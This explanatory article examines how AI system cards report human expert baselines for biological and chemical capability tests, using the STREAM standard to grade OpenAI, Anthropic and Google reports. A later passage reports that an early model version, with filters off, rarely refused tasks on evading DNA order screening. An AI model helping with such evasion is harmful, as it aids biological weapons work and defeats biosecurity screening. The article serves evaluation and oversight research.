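An outsider can recompute an expert baseline only if the developer publishes the data behind it. OpenAI's baseline for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile of twelve scores, but the GPT-5 system card gives neither the individual scores nor their average. Readers therefore can't work out what the baseline would be if OpenAI had used the median or left out the best participant.

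*STREAM (ChemBio)* is an attempt to fix this for chemical and biological tests. Eight researchers, most of them at METR, SecureBio and GovAI, published it in August 2025 after asking 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies for comments. It lists 28 items that a system card should disclose about these tests, and a grader gives each item a full point, half a point or nothing. Only information in the card counts, so a developer that uses a published test gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the original paper.

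### What STREAM asks about the experts

Three of the 28 items apply when a test has a human baseline.

| Item | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit (one point) |
|---|---|---|
| The people | How many there were; for experts, their field and their education or professional experience | Also how the developer recruited them, and anything in the recruitment likely to bias the sample |
| Their scores | A suitable summary, such as the average | Also a measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important difference between their test and the model's |
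| Their conditions | How long they had, and which resources, such as internet access | Also what motivated them, how long a typical question took, and any problems during the test |

The full-credit details let a reader do calculations that the developer didn't publish. In one of STREAM's invented examples, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Half the width of that interval is 10.3 points, which for 15 people is about 2.14 standard errors. The standard error is therefore 4.8 points, and the standard deviation is 4.8 × √15, or about 19 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the 80th percentile, which the example doesn't report, is near 78%. A model scoring 70% would then beat the average expert but not a strong one.

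STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not how well the test was done, so a high grade means only that a reader has enough information to judge the baseline. A baseline of five unpaid first-year students given ten minutes could get full marks if the developer disclosed all of those details, while a careful baseline described in one line would get almost none.

A developer that has no human baseline must explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. STREAM accepts that a baseline may be too costly or legally difficult, or that models may outperform experts by so much that human scores are no longer informative. The last reason already applies to several biology tests. The obvious substitute is a comparison with earlier models, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns of a "ratcheting" effect. Suppose a developer calls a new model "similar" to the last one whenever it gains less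 than five points. If five releases in a row gain four points each, every one would be called "similar" despite a total gain of 20 points.

### The GPT-5 card, line by line

The GPT-5 card came out in the same month as STREAM, so OpenAI had little chance to follow the standard. The table breaks the three items into their parts and checks the card's biology section against each part.

| | Virology test | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Tacit-knowledge test | TroubleshootingBench |
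|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | absent | stated | absent | stated |
| Qualifications | partly ("domain expert") | partly (PhD and laboratory experience, no field) | partly (PhD, no field) | partly (PhD, no field) |
| Recruitment | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Score | stated | stated | stated | stated |
| Uncertainty | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Reason for the statistic | absent | absent | absent | absent |
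| Differences from the model's test | partly (tailored subsets) | absent | absent | absent |
| Time allowed | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Tools and internet | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Motivation | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| STREAM points, out of 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

That makes three out of twelve points. A strict grader would give two, because STREAM's minimum includes the experts' field, and OpenAI states the field of the people who wrote TroubleshootingBench but not of those who took it.

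The unreported test conditions matter most on ProtocolQA, where models have stayed below the 54% expert baseline. If the experts had five minutes per question and no internet, 54% is a low baseline, and a model that misses it is well short of a good adviser. If they had an hour and could search the literature, the baseline may be higher than a novice's adviser would score, and models may already have passed a fairer baseline.

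The GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, is slightly better. OpenAI gives the number of virology experts and explains that the consensus on the tacit-knowledge test is the most common expert answer to each question. But it still doesn't report how many experts gave those answers, although a consensus score of this kind rises with the size of the group. OpenAI also omits the ProtocolQA median and no longer mentions that experts answered tailored subsets of the virology test. The experts' time, tools and motivation are still missing. A lenient grader would give the card 3.5 points out of twelve.

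### Other developers

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who also co-wrote STREAM, graded the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two graders worked separately, then all three settled disagreements together. They sent the results to the companies for comment.

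OpenAI met at least the minimum on 11 of the 20 items that applied to ProtocolQA. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. Every company missed the same seven items, including an example question and a statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues caution that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. Nobody seems to have published STREAM grades for a 2026 card.

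Longer reports aren't necessarily clearer. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has 217 pages, but the blogger thezvi complains in his post *Gemini 4 Argon* that for some scores he had "no way to tell what they meant".

Anthropic's 2026 cards are harder to grade because some of their human comparisons aren't test scores. In its November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes at length, Anthropic describes an exercise in which people worked with the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. STREAM's first version doesn't cover such exercises, but some of its questions still apply:

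| | Claude Mythos 5.2 exercise |
|---|---|
| Number of people | stated (16 in each scenario) |
| Time | stated (16 hours) |
| Performance without the model | partly (an estimate by the graders) |

The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Nobody checked this by doing the work without the model. If the graders' estimates are as noisy as METR's, the true time behind a single estimate of 15 days could be anywhere from four to sixty days, and the rise from 8.4 to 15 could be chance. Averaging several graders' estimates would reduce the noise but wouldn't correct a tendency to overestimate. Most participants also reported that they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model, which is an opinion rather than a measurement.

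Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. thezvi agrees, but wants to know what higher number would have triggered it. STREAM includes an item for developers to name the evidence that would have changed their verdict and register it beforehand with a credible outsider. That evidence is especially hard to name when the verdict doesn't depend on a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model below the same threshold because its weaknesses limit how well it can "substitute for scarce human expertise". Readers can't recompute that judgement, so Anthropic's reasons for it matter more.

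### Official guidance

Developers also test for dangerous abilities because of official commitments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes these tests as a key part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and of AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. It cites the European Commission on the need to draw out a model's best performance.

For human baselines, STREAM relies partly on guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It cites the institute for the idea that expert-level performance marks a highly competent model, and for ways to get a strong performance from people, which might include more time, suitable tools and good incentives.

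NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on automated tests in July. The document is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. They usually inherit a test's human baseline along with its questions, and have to check whether the baseline still fits.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) that reports on studies with human participants describe the participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the AI system. Experience with AI matters for the control group in a trial, since someone who uses chatbots every day may get more out of an older one than a beginner would.

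### When the test changes and the baseline doesn't

Reusing a baseline saves money and lets readers compare models from different companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both compare their models with SecureBio's virology experts. According to a summary by hugobowne, in *RSP Evaluations*, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's score of 0.574 with the same expert average of 0.221. Any flaw in that group of experts affects both companies' cards.

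A more common problem is that the test changes after the experts have taken it. Marking every correct statement, as the current virology test requires, is much harder than choosing a single one. Suppose an expert judges any one statement correctly 80% of the time. The chance of judging all four statements in a question correctly is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and with seven statements it falls to 21%. If exactly one of four statements is true and the expert only has to choose it, guessing among those that look true, the chance is about 62%.

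A model with the same knowledge as this expert would score 62% on the single-answer version. If the developer compared that with the expert's 41%, the model would seem to be 21 points ahead.

Reed and colleagues showed why Google should have published expert scores by adding scores from earlier papers to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the others. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini. Reed and colleagues disclosed this in the caption, but anyone who looked only at the bars would have overestimated Gemini's lead.

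The choice of format can also hide differences between models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the single-answer version, but on the harder version SecureBio measured 35% for o1 and 44% for o3. Comparing 59% with the experts' 22.1% on the harder version would put both models 37 points ahead, while their leads on that version are 13 and 22 points. By October 2026, OpenAI had put the format in the test's name, which its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists as "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting".

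When OpenAI made ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions open-ended, it recruited 19 scientists to take the new version. This was the right choice, because multiple-choice answers can't be converted into open-ended ones. Removing questions is easier to handle, because the developer can recompute the baseline without them if it kept each expert's answer to each question.

Differences in tools and safeguards can make a comparison unfair even when the questions are the same. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on World Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra could search the web and the models it was compared with could not. An expert baseline needs the same check, which is impossible when the card omits whether the experts could search.

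Infobae also gives an example of how refusals affect a score. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) as Astra but refuses fewer biology questions. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra scored 63.3% and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%, both below the experts' 80%. The 15-point difference came mostly from fewer refusals. With refusals credited, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0%, and OpenAI used that figure for its decision.

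### Dangerous details

Developers have fair reasons to resist calls for more disclosure. A sample question about a dangerous virus, or a list of the steps that experts find hardest, could help an attacker. Published questions can also end up in training data, which spoils the test.

Concern about helping someone make a weapon explains missing sample questions better than it explains missing baselines, because the number of experts, their hours and their pay would not help anyone make one. Very small fields are an exception. If a developer describes six specialists from a population of a few hundred by employer and years of experience, colleagues may identify them, and some may have agreed to take part only in confidence.

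*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that the developer give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the card. The developer then loses no points for omitting the details. Developers can often publish a sample question after redacting it, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests removing the name of the virus. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing one question contaminates a test far less than publishing all of them.

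A third party with access to the model can find problems as well as confirm details. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, rarely refused tasks about evading the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every time. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release and published its findings about two weeks after.

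This arrangement has two weaknesses. Readers can't check the details themselves, so they have to trust the party that did, and that party may not be independent of the baseline it is checking. SecureBio built the virology test and tested the experts on it, and two of STREAM's authors work there, so somebody else should vouch for that baseline. However, SecureBio keeps control of its analysis and public reports. Developers see the reports in advance and can flag confidential business information for removal, which is a narrower power than editing the conclusions.

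### Questions to ask about an "expert-level" claim

Most of these can be answered in a sentence or two, if the developer recorded the information at the time.

- How many people took the test, what was their field, and how did the developer find them?
- Are they the kind of expert that the threshold describes?
- Which number is the line (average, median, percentile, consensus or best score), and would the verdict change with another one?
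- Did the experts answer the same questions as the model, in the same format and with the same scoring?
- How long did they have, could they use the internet or AI, and what did they gain by trying hard?
- How large is the uncertainty in the gap between model and experts, counting both the choice of experts and the choice of questions?
- Is the model's score from one attempt, an average or the best of several, and how did the developer count refusals?
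- Did the developer choose the line before or after it saw the model's score?
- If the developer withheld details, who outside the company has seen them, and did that party build the test?
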